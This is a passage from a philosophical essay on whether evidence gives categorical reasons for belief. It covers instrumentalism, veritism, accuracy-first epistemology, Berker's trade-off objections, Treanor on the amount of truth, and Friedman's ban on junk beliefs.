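In *The Game of Belief*, Maguire and Woods take the comparison with chess further by distinguishing what is correct by the standards of an activity from what a person "just plain" ought to do. Suppose a passer-by threatens to punch you if you move your knight to the strongest square. The threat doesn't make the move weaker. In a world championship, you just plain ought to make the move and take the punch, but in a casual game with a friend you ought not to.

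Suppose a move in a game would strengthen your position but get you punched. To decide whether to make it, you have to weigh the punch against how much winning matters and how much the move would improve your chances. Facts about the position explain only which move is correct. Maguire and Woods call the considerations that explain what you just plain ought to do "authoritative" reasons, and they suggest that all of these are practical.

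They say the same about belief. Your evidence determines which belief is correct, but your practical reasons determine whether you ought to have it. Suppose you have to cut one of two wires, your evidence strongly suggests that cutting the green one will blow up the building, and someone offers you fifty dollars not to believe this. You ought to believe it anyway, because avoiding an explosion matters more than the money. Now suppose you can't affect the wires, and someone will blow up the building if you have the correct belief. Then you ought not to have it, although it is still correct.

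This lets an instrumentalist accept much of Kelly's argument. The photographs make it correct for Kelly to believe that Russell was left-handed, and they support this belief as strongly for him as for the biographer. If Kelly concluded that Russell was right-handed, we could fairly criticise his reasoning. But Maguire and Woods think that if he has no practical reason to be right about it, his authoritative reasons favour neither belief.

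Maguire and Woods also think people ought to have no opinion on useless matters, to save storage space. So if Kelly can't help believing the photographs, he ends up with a correct belief that he ought not to have. Maguire and Woods leave open that everyone might have some slight practical reason to be correct, but don't argue for one.

The view also faces Berker's difficulty, in which stronger evidence for a claim makes it acceptable to believe the opposite. Suppose a woman would find it terrible to believe that her partner is unfaithful and unpleasant to be unsure. Having the correct attitude is worth 4 to her, the next best 1 and the worst 0, but believing him unfaithful reduces the total by 10 and having no opinion reduces it by 2.

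| Her evidence | Believe he is unfaithful | Have no opinion | Believe he is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 1 − 10 = −9 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Strongly suggests he is unfaithful | 4 − 10 = −6 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

When the evidence is balanced, she ought to have no opinion. When it strongly suggests he is unfaithful, she ought to believe that he is faithful. Maguire and Woods admit that their view can have this result. They say the rule against it governs which beliefs are correct, and seems to govern what we ought to believe only because the two usually coincide.

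*Why Belief is No Game* (2021), a reply on a philosophy blog, rejects their general approach. One reason for doubt is that belief seems to differ from chess when the incentives are extreme. If a demon will punish everyone for your playing well, you no longer have a good reason to play well. But if he will punish everyone for your following the evidence, it still seems rational to believe what the evidence supports, even though you have an overwhelming practical reason not to.

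An instrumentalist can answer that "rational" here just means "correct by the epistemic standard". But many philosophers use the word for something with more authority than a rule of chess. Thorstad argues in *Against the newer evidentialists* that two recent ways of keeping a separate, evidence-based kind of rationality face opposite problems. David Christensen's account may correctly describe what rationality requires, but it doesn't establish a distinctively epistemic kind. Maguire and Woods do describe something distinctively epistemic, but they need to explain why we should call it rationality. They may not need to call it that, since an instrumentalist who talks only of correct beliefs can still say everything she wants to about Kelly.

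### Does choosing a means require reasons to believe?

Siegel and Kelly both argue that instrumental reasoning already relies on epistemic reasons. The student raises her hand because she believes the lecturer calls on people who do. If she had no reason to believe this, it is hard to see how raising her hand could be rational. So epistemic reasons can't all come from instrumental ones.

Critics have turned this thought into a regress, which needs two premises:

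1. Taking a means to a goal is instrumentally rational only if it is epistemically rational to believe that the means is suitable.
2. Having a belief is epistemically rational only if it is instrumentally rational, as a means to believing truths and avoiding falsehoods.

By the first premise, the student is rational to raise her hand only if it is epistemically rational for her to believe that this will get the lecturer's attention. By the second, that belief must be an instrumentally rational means to the truth. So, by the first premise again, it must be epistemically rational for her to believe that holding that belief is a good way to get the truth. This further belief must also be instrumentally rational, which requires another belief about it, and so on without end. Nobody has infinitely many such beliefs, or grounds for them, so it would never be rational to do anything.

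*On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) lists Foley, Laudan, Bertrand Russell and Herbert Simon among those who think instrumental rationality is the only kind. They seem to be the natural targets of the regress argument, but Foley's 1987 theory can avoid the regress because it rejects the first premise. It requires only that the student would think raising her hand effective if she reflected carefully, not that she have a further rational belief. The drawback is that someone whose careful reflection supports consulting horoscopes may count as rational.

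Other instrumentalists can reject the second premise. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes Patrick Bondy's view that an epistemic reason is something that indicates that a belief is true, and that epistemic rationality is the kind that corresponds to such reasons. On this view, usefulness explains only why these reasons have any authority. The student's belief is then epistemically rational because she has seen the lecturer call on people with raised hands, and the regress stops there.

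A critic can ask whether the student also needs a reason to believe that following this evidence will help her. An instrumentalist can reply that following it gives the student what she wants even if she has no opinion about whether it will, just as a patient has a reason to take a drug that will cure him even if he has never heard of it. But it wouldn't be rational for the patient to swallow an unlabelled pill, so the instrumentalist has to distinguish what people have reason to do from what is rational given their evidence. Kelly can then repeat his earlier challenge to describe evidence without already assuming that it gives people reasons.

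According to Wrenn's *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity*, Siegel drew the broader conclusion that instrumental value and means-end "oughts" can exist only if justified belief is intrinsically valuable or simply having a mind obliges people to have justified beliefs. Wrenn answers that Siegel assumes epistemic norms must bind people, when they may only need to apply to people, as the rule about doubling applies to Jeff.

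Siegel (2019), in *Epistemic Rationality*, still opposes philosophers who think that any epistemic norms must be about satisfying goals. He grants in his subtitle, "Not (Just) Instrumental", that rationality is partly instrumental.

Suppose Siegel is right that people can't pursue goals unless some epistemic reasons are categorical. The student would then have a categorical reason to believe what her evidence shows about the lecturer. It wouldn't follow that Kelly has a categorical reason to believe what his evidence shows about Russell, because he isn't choosing a means to anything. A critic would have to add that evidence gives reasons in the same way on every subject. This is plausible, since it would be odd if evidence gave categorical reasons only when someone needed it. But the modest instrumentalist denies this in Kelly's case, so the critic needs an argument for it.

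### If evidence gives no categorical reasons, does morality?

In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo used the comparison between moral and epistemic reasons to argue against sceptics such as Mackie. He argued, roughly, that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either, because both have the same supposedly objectionable features. But there are epistemic facts, such as the fact that the photographs give people a reason to think Russell was left-handed. So there are moral facts.

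The moral sceptic cannot easily deny that there are epistemic facts, because if nobody ever has a reason to believe anything, nobody has a reason to believe moral scepticism.

An instrumentalist can instead reject the first step, as Côté-Bouchard and Clayton Littlejohn do in *Knowledge, Reasons, and Errors about Error Theory* (2018). They agree that claims about knowledge and justification are often true, but deny that the truth of these claims depends on categorical reasons. The moral sceptic thinks moral claims do depend on such reasons. So someone can hold that all moral claims are mistaken without saying the same of epistemic claims.

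Cowie defends a similar position in *Morality and Epistemic Judgement* (2019). He thinks epistemic reasons are merely institutional, like the reasons that the rules of chess supply. One argument against moral reasons is that a genuine reason must connect with something the person could care about. This argument doesn't threaten institutional reasons, because a move can be illegal in chess whether or not the player cares. Cowie adds that sceptics could also plausibly reject epistemic facts. They could still maintain that their theory is true and that certain observations make it probable, and anyone who wants to know whether it is true would have a hypothetical reason to consider those observations.

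This defence creates a problem for people who aren't sceptics. If "you ought to believe it" can be true just because a standard requires it, a sceptic can ask why "you ought not to be cruel" isn't true in the same way, with no authority over people who don't care. An instrumentalist who thinks morality does have that authority needs to explain the difference. Papineau, for instance, isn't a sceptic. He lets moral value give people reasons to believe truths, as when doctors have a duty to know how to cure diseases, and says that every philosopher faces the puzzle of moral value. But an instrumentalist who accepts categorical moral reasons can't object to epistemic ones merely because they are categorical. She has to say that nothing in our practice of judging beliefs requires them.

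### What intrinsicalists have to explain

Intrinsicalists can say that Kelly has a strong reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, that the student's planning rests on good reasons, and that the comparison with morality holds. But they have to explain why a norm would bind people even when nothing they care about and nothing morally important depends on it.

In his half of Papineau and Tanney, Papineau asks why we ought to judge that 1,002 is the result of adding 2 to 1,000. He argues that the reason can't be that someone is disposed to judge this way, since that person might be systematically wrong, and so might a whole community. He thinks his opponents end up saying that such norms are basic and have no further explanation. His own explanation is that judging this way is a means to judging truly, which people often have moral or personal reasons to want.

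Papineau also asks how intrinsicalists would weigh John's false belief against the distress it spares him. If the epistemic failing has a definite weight, it should make sense to ask how bad it would have to be to outweigh a given amount of distress, and he finds this question odd. If it has no weight, it is hard to see how it bears on what John ought to do. Intrinsicalists can answer that epistemic and practical norms settle different questions, but they would then have to give up a single answer to what John ought to believe, all things considered.

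Willoughby adds that, in nearly every case, usefulness already explains why people developed epistemic norms, teach them and admire those who follow them, yet intrinsicalists posit a second source of reasons. *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, by Cowie, treats a similar coincidence as embarrassing for intrinsicalists. Cowie thinks the older arguments from naturalism have little force against people who don't already accept instrumentalism, and the same may be true of Papineau's complaint. Every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and an intrinsicalist may be content to stop at the fact that evidence gives reasons.

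Some intrinsicalists do offer an explanation, called constitutivism. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, points out that part of what it is to play chess is that certain norms apply to you. Likewise, part of what it is to have a belief may be that epistemic norms apply to you. Hanson thinks this approach suits epistemic norms better than moral ones. If she is right, epistemic norms could have a source that moral norms lack, which would also weaken Cuneo's comparison.

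This explains why the norm applies to Kelly as soon as he has a belief about Russell. But the rules of chess also apply to Papineau's player who doesn't care about winning, and they don't seem to give him a reason to save his queen. A constitutivist can reply that the player can stop playing, whereas nobody can stop having beliefs. Yet if someone forced him to play, he still wouldn't have a reason to play well unless something depended on the result. So the constitutivist also has to show that belief differs from chess in some other way.

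## Does valuing truth for its own sake escape the objection?

Some philosophers think that true belief is good, and that people ought to believe whatever promotes this good, whether or not they want true beliefs. If they are right, it doesn't matter that Kelly has no interest in which hand Russell wrote with.

### A good that doesn't depend on desire

Epistemic consequentialism is the view that beliefs, or ways of forming them, are right because of the epistemically good results they produce. It takes its structure from consequentialism in ethics. A classical utilitarian, for example, holds that pleasure is good and pain is bad, ranks actions by how much of each they produce, and calls the highest-ranked action right. An epistemic consequentialist likewise ranks beliefs, or ways of forming them, by how well they promote something epistemically good, and uses the ranking to work out which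 beliefs are justified.

True belief is usually taken to be what is good for its own sake, and false belief what is bad. Goldman named this position "veritism" in 1999, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*. The best-known example is his own theory, process reliabilism, which counts a belief as justified if a reliable process, such as seeing or remembering, produced it. By this standard, Kelly's belief about Russell is justified even if he doesn't care about the subject, because he formed it by looking at clear photographs and drawing the obvious conclusion.

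Many instrumentalists also talk about the goal of truth, but they think it gives Kelly a reason only if the truth serves some goal of his, whereas veritists apply the standard to everyone. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues against the whole approach, but he agrees that it is no objection to veritism that some of us don't want the truth about every subject. Similarly, it is no objection to utilitarianism that someone has no wish to prevent a certain pain. Berker adds that Kelly's argument has a different target, because it depends on the claim that people don't always have the goals in question.

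Berker finds consequentialist thinking almost everywhere in recent epistemology. For example, Goldman and Laurence BonJour disagree about whether people must be able to recognise what makes their beliefs justified, but both think of justification as a means to truth. BonJour says that it would otherwise be "of dubious worth".

### Credences that are closer to the truth

James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew apply a similar idea to credences in their programme of accuracy-first epistemology. They take accuracy to be the basic epistemic good and aim to derive the norms for credences from it.

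Like Brössel and colleagues, they rely on Joyce's theorem about credences that break the laws of probability. For example, whether or not it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have a total squared error of 0.52, while credences of 0.5 in each have a total squared error of 0.50.

A little algebra shows that the same kind of improvement is available for any pair of credences that don't add up to 1. Write $a$ for a person's credence in rain, $b$ for her credence in no rain, and $s$ for $a+b-1$, the amount by which the two together exceed 1. If she lowers each credence by $s/2$ and it rains, her total squared error is

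$$\left(1-a+\tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2+\left(b-\tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2=(1-a)^2+b^2-\tfrac{s^2}{2}.$$

So her error falls by $s^2/2$ whether it rains or stays dry. In the example, $s$ is 0.2, so her error falls by 0.02. If her credences add up to less than 1, $s$ is negative and the change raises them both.

The reliable biography makes it 95% likely that a long-dead philosopher was left-handed. When we scored credences instrumentally, by the decisions a person might face, 0.95 and 0.5 did equally well for someone whose choices would never depend on his handedness. If accuracy is good in itself, 0.95 is better for everyone, whatever their choices, because its expected squared error is 0.0475 and that of 0.5 is 0.25.

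Gélineau thinks arguments about updating support consequentialism. Philosophers who defend conditionalization try to show that it maximises expected accuracy, and some who reject it argue that another rule does better. Both sides assume that a rule for forming beliefs should help us reach the truth. But a non-consequentialist can agree that accuracy is relevant while denying that it alone explains epistemic norms.

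### Should we believe every truth?

If accuracy is good, the ideal seems to be believing every truth and no falsehoods. Jennifer Rose Carr argues in *Against the Truth Norm* that this isn't an ideal even for a being with an unlimited mind, because some truths are about our own beliefs.

Suppose that Russell was left-handed and you don't believe it. If you believed both of these truths, the second would be false. So if you believed everything that is true now, you would have a false belief.

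The view that you ought to believe whatever you would believe if you were omniscient has absurd consequences, because an omniscient version of you would believe things about herself that you ought not to believe about yourself now. She would believe that she is omniscient, which is false of you. She would also know how to cure cancer, so she would believe that she was going to spread the cure or, if she kept quiet, that she was letting people die needlessly. Carr even considers a version who is omniscient for only a moment, and who would therefore believe that she was about to lose almost all her beliefs.

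Accuracy-first epistemologists have a related problem, which Carr takes from Clinton Castro and Olav Vassend. Suppose that a claim is true and that nobody has a credence in it above 0.5. Given those facts, the most accurate credence you can have in the claim is 0.5, since a higher one would contradict the second fact. But you can still have a credence of 0 in its negation, so the most accurate credences available add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

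Castro and Vassend show that if we measure accuracy by closeness to this ideal, we have to criticise someone who has a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, and who is certain that everyone else's credence in heads is at most 0.5. Some other set of credences is sure to be closer to the ideal than hers. But her credences are reasonable for an ordinary coin toss. The method that favoured credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in the rain example therefore counts against them here.

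An accuracy-first epistemologist could leave out beliefs about one's own beliefs. Carr thinks this would be arbitrary and that there is no clear line to draw. For example, whether you are secretive depends partly on what you know and don't tell people.

Carr's argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that rational people try to approximate omniscience. It is less of a problem for Goldman's theory, which requires only that a true belief about a question be better than a false one. Kelly can have a true belief about which hand Russell used to write without changing that fact. Carr allows that beliefs closer to the truth may be more valuable, and that this may help to explain which beliefs are rational on limited evidence. She denies only that we ought to maximise this value.

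### Why should Kelly care?

Veritists can judge Kelly's beliefs by a standard he doesn't care about, but they also need to explain why he should care about it.

Instrumentalists could say that true belief is simply good, as utilitarians say about pleasure. Kelly's indifference to Russell's handedness would then be a mistake, though perhaps a small one. Gélineau tests this with an immortal being who has unlimited mental capacity and no practical concerns. This being can't say that she has better things to do than learn the 323rd entry in the Wichita phone directory. If every true belief were good, she ought to learn it, along with the number of grains of sand on a beach. Gélineau sees little to envy in such a life and concludes that these truths aren't valuable for their own sake.

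It is hard to know how much to trust a reaction to such a strange being, and some people may think she would be doing something mildly worthwhile. Gélineau's other argument is more convincing. True beliefs about the people we love are much more valuable than true beliefs about phone directories. If the value of true beliefs explained which beliefs are justified, we would expect the evidence needed for a justified belief to depend on how much the subject matters. But reliabilists apply the same test to every subject, so the value they appeal to doesn't seem to be the ordinary value of having a true belief.

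Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard make the weaker claim that truth is the basic good from the epistemic point of view, just as there may be basic goods in the domains of wine or coffee. Pritchard says truth could be the basic epistemic good and still have no value at all in the ordinary sense.

Perrine (2021), in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, objects that the weaker claim gives nobody a reason to care. Intimidating immigrants is good from a white supremacist point of view, but adopting that point of view doesn't make it appropriate to value intimidation. So Kelly can accept that his belief about Russell is good from the epistemic point of view and still ask why that matters. Papineau's chess player, who doesn't care about winning, can ask the same about his queen.

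Perrine also considers the reply that people with true beliefs tend to live longer. This gives people a reason to want true beliefs, but it is the kind of reason Kornblith offers. The fact that true beliefs are good from the epistemic point of view adds nothing to this reason.

Perrine concludes that epistemic value must be a kind of genuine value, so that someone who doesn't care about it is making a mistake. But if every true belief has this value, he needs an answer to Gélineau's case of the immortal.

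In a 2017 article, Côté-Bouchard argued that epistemic norms don't get their authority from value. If they did, following them would always have to be good in some relevant sense, and he thinks no such sense covers completely trivial subjects. Intrinsicalists such as Worsnip can accept this because they don't need to say that a truth's value gives us the reason to believe it. A modest instrumentalist can accept it too, and conclude that the norms have no authority over Kelly here.

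Veritists avoid Kelly's argument as he stated it, but they face a similar one. Many truths that serve none of our goals don't seem worth having for their own sake either.

### One false belief for many true ones

Critics also object that consequentialists get the wrong answer about which beliefs are justified. Roderick Firth raised an early version of this objection in 1981, and Berker has developed it in the most detail.

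In Berker's main example, a scientist has weighed the evidence and concluded that there is no God. She applies for a grant from a religious foundation that funds only people who believe in God. If she could get herself to believe in God, she would probably gain one false belief and, through the research the grant funds, hundreds of important true ones. If we just add up the true beliefs and subtract the false ones, she ought to believe in God. But this belief would clearly be irrational.

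An instrumentalist who thinks all reasons for belief come from goals can say that the grant gives her a reason, and then try to explain why it seems to be the wrong kind of reason. A consequentialist will find it harder to call the benefits merely practical, because they consist of true beliefs, which she counts as epistemically good.

Berker thinks the problem comes from the structure of consequentialism. Consequentialists recognise many separate goods and usually resolve conflicts between them by adding them up. In ethics, this seems to imply that a surgeon should kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Critics complain that consequentialists ignore the separateness of persons, since the benefit to the five doesn't compensate the one who dies. Berker complains that consequentialists about belief likewise ignore the separateness of propositions, since learning hundreds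 of truths about chemistry doesn't make up for believing in God against the evidence.

He does not object to weighing the chance of a true belief about one question against the risk of a false belief about the same question. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper's gardener does this when he decides whether to believe that the chemical is harmful. The problem arises when gains on one question count towards a belief about another.

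Foley's goal would rule out the scientist's belief, because it concerns only what she believes now, and her discoveries would come later. But some trade-offs involve only present beliefs. A man might trust his memory only because he thinks it is perfect, despite good evidence that it isn't. If he accepted that it was flawed, he would immediately stop believing hundreds of true things he remembers. Thinking his memory is perfect therefore gives him more true beliefs now, but it is still irrational.

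### Three ways to avoid the trade-offs

Reliabilists can reply that they assess ways of forming beliefs, not the results of individual beliefs. The scientist would believe in God because she wanted a grant, and people who believe things for money aren't usually right. So on their view her belief is unjustified, however many truths it leads to.

Berker answers with the example of a person who, whenever they wonder whether a whole number is prime, believes that it isn't. Only 25 of the first 100 numbers are prime, and only 78,498 of the first million, so this process gives the right answer 75% of the time in the first range and 92% in the second. It becomes more reliable as the range gets larger. Reliabilists therefore seem committed to saying that this person is justified in believing that 7 isn't prime.

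Gélineau replies that Goldman has in mind general processes such as perception, memory and inference, which don't depend on the subject. In his original paper, Goldman also required that the person have no other reliable process available that would have led to a different belief. Anyone can check by division that 7 is prime, so the belief that it isn't is unjustified. Berker argues in *Reply to Goldman* (2015) that Goldman's own responses either restrict the types of process in implausible ways or leave cases with the same structure.

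The requirement about available processes seems to deal with the number 7. If you knew only that a computer had picked a number at random from the first million, you could reasonably be 92% confident that it wasn't prime. But relying on how rare primes are is a bad process for someone looking at 7, because she could easily do better by dividing. A person who divides when she can and otherwise relies on the rarity of primes will also have more true beliefs, so a reliabilist can explain why she should do this.

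If true belief is a good that people should promote, it isn't clear why the scientist should stick to reliable processes when she can see that an exception would produce more true beliefs. Willoughby raised a similar question about why you should follow epistemic norms as a general policy when doing so doesn't serve your goals. Reliabilists give the right verdict about the scientist, but the value of true belief doesn't explain it.

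Consequentialists could instead bar trade-offs by assessing each belief only for whether it is itself likely to be true. The scientist's discoveries would then be irrelevant. Berker thinks this restriction is arbitrary. Someone who believed pleasure was the only good couldn't reasonably ignore the pleasures an action leads to later.

Gélineau replies that the restriction is arbitrary only if we think of truth as good the way utilitarians think of pleasure as good. He borrows a strategy from Philippa Foot's defense of the view that we may not kill one person even to prevent five other killings. Critics of that view say it is irrational to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Foot answers that its defenders should never have agreed to rank states of affairs the way consequentialists do.

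Similarly, Gélineau thinks that "epistemic value" should be only a placeholder for whatever explains epistemic norms. He notes that the term doesn't appear in Goldman's early work on reliabilism. We can say that a belief is justified if the person formed it in a way likely to produce a true belief, without saying that people ought to produce as many true beliefs as possible.

He uses the same strategy against an objection by Jane Friedman. When you look for your water bottle and see it on your desk, you could also learn that there is a yellow highlighter in the pencil jar and a coffee cup next to the bottle. If we ought to maximise our knowledge, you do something wrong by learning only where the bottle is, and nobody thinks you do. He replies that if "epistemic value" is only a placeholder, you don't have to maximise anything.

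This seems to be the best reply to Berker, but it abandons the claim that could have given Kelly a reason to care. If truth isn't really good, its goodness can't give him a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed. Gélineau accepts that his account describes the structure of epistemic norms but doesn't explain why we should follow them. He suggests that we might have reason to follow them because some true beliefs are useful, or because we owe it to others to be reliable sources, but he doubts that either would give everyone a reason in every case.

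A veritist could keep the claim that truth is good but say that we should respect this good instead of producing as much of it as possible. Many people think about human life this way when they say that the surgeon mustn't kill his patient. On this view, if the scientist believed in God for the sake of a grant, she would fail to respect the truth about God, even if she went on to discover hundreds of other truths. This would explain why such trade-offs are wrong. But Kelly could still ask whether the truth about which hand Russell wrote with deserves any respect.

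## Are some truths worth more than others?

If true belief is good for its own sake, as veritists think, even the dullest truth should be worth something. Sosa tested this idea in 2001 with an example that Treanor quotes in *The Measure of Knowledge* (2013). You are in a dentist's waiting room and other patients have all the magazines. You could spend the time learning entries from the telephone book, or how many millimetres each grain in a cubic foot of Sahara sand lies from every other. A billion grains would give about 500 million billion truths of the second kind. Sosa thinks you aren't rationally bound to pursue any of these truths, even if you will only doze off instead.

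His example is about what to investigate. A person who already has the evidence can also ask whether to form a belief and, if so, which one. Suppose a bored patient does open the telephone book and sees that the first entry is Aaronson. She had no reason to look. It is less clear whether she ought to form a belief about the entry. But if she forms one, it should be that the entry is Aaronson, not Abbott. Kelly already separates gathering evidence from believing on the basis of it, and the patient's case shows that the second of these involves two separate questions.

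### Truths that answer someone's question

Goldman holds that true beliefs have value when they answer questions that interest people. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he scores people on a question by their degree of belief in the true answer. If Russell was left-handed, a biographer whose degree of belief in this rises from 0.5 to 0.95 gains 0.45, and the gain matters because the question interests her. Goldman's example of a question that interests hardly anyone is "What is the 323rd entry in the Wichita phone directory?" Müller and Díaz later used this example in their survey.

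On this account, a person's interests have to include questions he would benefit from having answered, as well as those he is curious about. Someone who has never heard of radon isn't curious about whether it is seeping into his cellar, but he is better off knowing.

Philip Kitcher applies a similar idea to science in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He argues that scientists look for significant truths, not truth in general, and that significance comes from practical needs and what people want to understand. A question can also become significant because its answer would help answer another significant question. The distance between two grains of sand would matter to a geologist if it helped her work out how dunes move. Kitcher holds that there is no fixed list of significant truths, since what people need and wonder about changes.

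These accounts explain why Sosa's patient can ignore the sand, but they make it harder for veritists to answer Kelly. Veritism seemed to escape Kelly's argument because it applied the standard of truth to everyone, whatever they wanted. If truths have value only when they answer questions that interest someone, the truth about Russell's handedness may have no value for Kelly, in which case it can't give him a reason to believe anything. A veritist could say that the biographer's interest is enough to make the truth valuable, but she would then need to explain why this gives Kelly a reason, as Grimm did by appealing to other people's needs.

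### Does physics contain more truth than sand?

Nick Treanor thinks that trivial truths are no problem for the view that inquiry aims at truth. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2012), he imagines two doors, one hiding a truth about the distance between two grains of sand and the other hiding the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse due to gravity. An inquirer would open the second door. Many philosophers conclude that she must want something besides truth, such as importance. Treanor replies that this follows only if both doors hide the same amount of truth.

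Treanor compares "Affan has a daughter" with "Affan has a daughter and a son". If both are true, an inquirer would rather learn the second, and nobody thinks this shows that she wants something other than truth, because she learns more truth from it. The word "and" makes the difference obvious here, but it is harder to see in other sentences. Russell observed that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he isn't alive now. Treanor compares counting sentences to counting swigs of whisky, which doesn't tell you how much is in the bottle.

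Michael DePaul compared two equally large sets of justified true beliefs. One contains a well-established scientific theory and the evidence for it, and the other contains simple sums and facts about what is passing through one's mind. DePaul thinks the first set is epistemically better, so he concludes that truth can't be all that matters. The same comparison can be made between a thousand sentences about distances between grains of sand and a thousand from a physics textbook. Treanor would say that the physics list contains more truth, so we need to know what a measure of the amount of truth would have to track.

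We can't measure how much truth a text contains by counting its sentences. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor compares the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about a Scottish castle. A publisher could print the whole encyclopaedia as one sentence, and it would still contain more truth than the pamphlet. Russell and Wittgenstein hoped to break ordinary claims down into basic ones, which we could then count, but Treanor thinks it is wildly speculative to suppose that our language has such a foundation. And although the pamphlet says that the castle is made of sandstone, it doesn't contain the full truth about what sandstone is.

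Counting also goes wrong when we measure ignorance. Suppose there are infinitely many truths, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A girl knows the first thousand at age ten and the first million as an adult. We can pair truth 1,001, the first she didn't know at ten, with truth 1,000,001, the first she doesn't know as an adult, then 1,002 with 1,000,002, and so on. Every truth she didn't know at ten has exactly one partner among those she doesn't know as an adult. So if we count truths, she is as ignorant as she was at ten, which is absurd.

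Treanor also denies that enabling people to do more is what makes one body of truth larger than another. People can do more because they know more, and we can't count abilities without counting the truths that people can bring about.

His own proposal is that a person knows more when the world is more similar to the way her knowledge represents it. He imagines that Smith learns everything in the *Britannica* about apples, while Jones learns a vast number of truths about points where no apple has ever had its centre of gravity. Smith knows much more about apples, even though Jones has learned more truths. Similarity can explain this because some features matter more to it than others. Two peas in a pod are more alike than a raven and a writing desk, even though we could list endless ways in which the raven and the desk are alike.

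Treanor concludes that inquirers neglect truths about sand for the same reason that gold miners prefer nuggets to dust. Miners prefer nuggets because a nugget contains more gold, so their preference doesn't show that they want anything besides gold.

The comparison with gold raises a difficulty, because enough gold dust is worth more than a nugget. If truth added up like gold, Sosa's cubic foot of sand could contain more of it than a physics textbook. Treanor can answer that similarity doesn't add up in this way. A portrait hardly becomes a better likeness when the painter gets another thousand pores right. But a person who knew all the distances between the grains would know almost exactly how the sand was arranged, and it isn't obvious that her picture of the world would resemble it less than a physicist's would.

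The usual measure of information doesn't help us decide whether some truths are worth more than others, because it depends on how improbable a message was before it arrived. Learning a ten-digit phone number that could have been any of ten billion provides about 33 bits, while learning whether there is life on other planets provides only one bit to someone who thought the chances were even.

So Treanor needs some similarities to matter more than others. He admits that similarity is poorly understood and that, to keep the ordinary idea of knowing more, someone has to defeat well-known arguments against objective overall similarity. If the similarities that count are the ones people care about, the amount of truth in a list depends on people's interests, and Treanor's answer becomes a version of Goldman's. But his criticism of the original argument doesn't depend on his own proposal. Anyone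 who uses the sand example to show that inquirers want more than truth still has to show that the two doors hide equal amounts of truth.

Even a perfect measure of a truth's size would make little difference to Kelly's argument. Size may explain how much effort a truth deserves, but it doesn't seem to explain how strongly the evidence supports that truth.

### A little value in every truth

Other philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, Michael Lynch and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, defend the value of every truth but think other things easily outweigh it. Bondy quotes Lynch's claim that it is good to believe only what is true, "other things being equal". Other things aren't equal in a waiting room, where a patient could rest instead. If the truth about the distance between two grains is worth one unit and her rest is worth fifty, she should rest, but the truth is still worth one unit.

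This reply answers the claim that trivial truths are worth nothing. The two doors raise a different problem, because an inquirer who had to choose between them would prefer the one about stars even if opening either took no effort. Defenders of the reply therefore need to say that some truths are worth more than others. Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, holds that truth can be a fundamental value without our having to value all truths equally. Treanor's idea that truths differ in size would be one way to explain the difference in value.

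Unlike Goldman's account, this one seems to give Kelly a reason. When he comes across the photographs by accident, he gives up nothing by learning which hand Russell used, so nothing outweighs the small value of the truth. But a small value, like Schroeder's slight chances of usefulness, seems to provide only a small reason, and Kelly claims to have a strong one. Lynch and the others can reply that value explains only why truth is worth having, and that evidence determines how strong each reason is. The strength of Kelly's reason would then come from something other than the value of the truth.

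### Cluttering the mind

Gilbert Harman went further and proposed in 1986 that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", because people have limited mental resources. He used this rule to argue against the idea that we ought to believe everything that follows from our beliefs, since that includes endless trivial claims.

*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) explains how Jane Friedman developed this rule in 2018. Friedman calls a question "junk" for a person at a certain time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of the person's interests then. A claim is junk if the question of whether it is true is junk. Her principle is that people must not believe claims that are junk for them. Russell's handedness is junk for Kelly by this definition, so under her principle he must not believe that Russell was left-handed, however good the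 photographs are.

Friedman thinks this has radical consequences. Either no genuine norm for revising beliefs depends on evidence alone, so that even whether a person may believe something depends partly on her interests, or purely evidential norms exist but the ban on junk regularly overrides them. In both cases, interests affect what a person ought to believe, as well as what she ought to investigate.

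Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reject the principle. They first set aside a version on which it is wrong to have any junk beliefs. Suppose you remember that a burner on your old stove ran hot, though you have moved house and nothing you care about depends on that stove. Remembering this doesn't mean there is anything wrong with you, and people might even praise your memory.

The more plausible version of Friedman's principle forbids forming new junk beliefs. Against this, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues imagine that you have excellent evidence that it will rain and that your neighbour takes an umbrella to work if it rains. No interest of yours depends on whether she will take one today, but the question crosses your mind and you see the answer at once. The principle forbids you to accept it. They think you are surely allowed to, since you have already asked the question and drawing the conclusion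 uses hardly any mental resources.

A defender of the principle could say that asking yourself a question is a way of being interested in it, so the question about the umbrella isn't junk. But then no question you consider is junk, even if its answer has no bearing on anything you want. The principle was meant to make belief depend on practical concerns, and it no longer does so if considering a question is enough to count as being interested in it.

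Another of Friedman's cases seems to support her. You have an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. Meanwhile, you could form many well-supported beliefs about the people going in and out of Grand Central Station, but you would lose count. She concludes that you ought not to form them. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply that, unlike the umbrella case, this one involves an urgent task that distraction would spoil. They also doubt that the belief itself is the mistake. By the time you conclude that more people are leaving the station than entering it, you have already looked away from the windows, wondered about the crowd and watched the doors, and drawing the conclusion takes almost no further effort.

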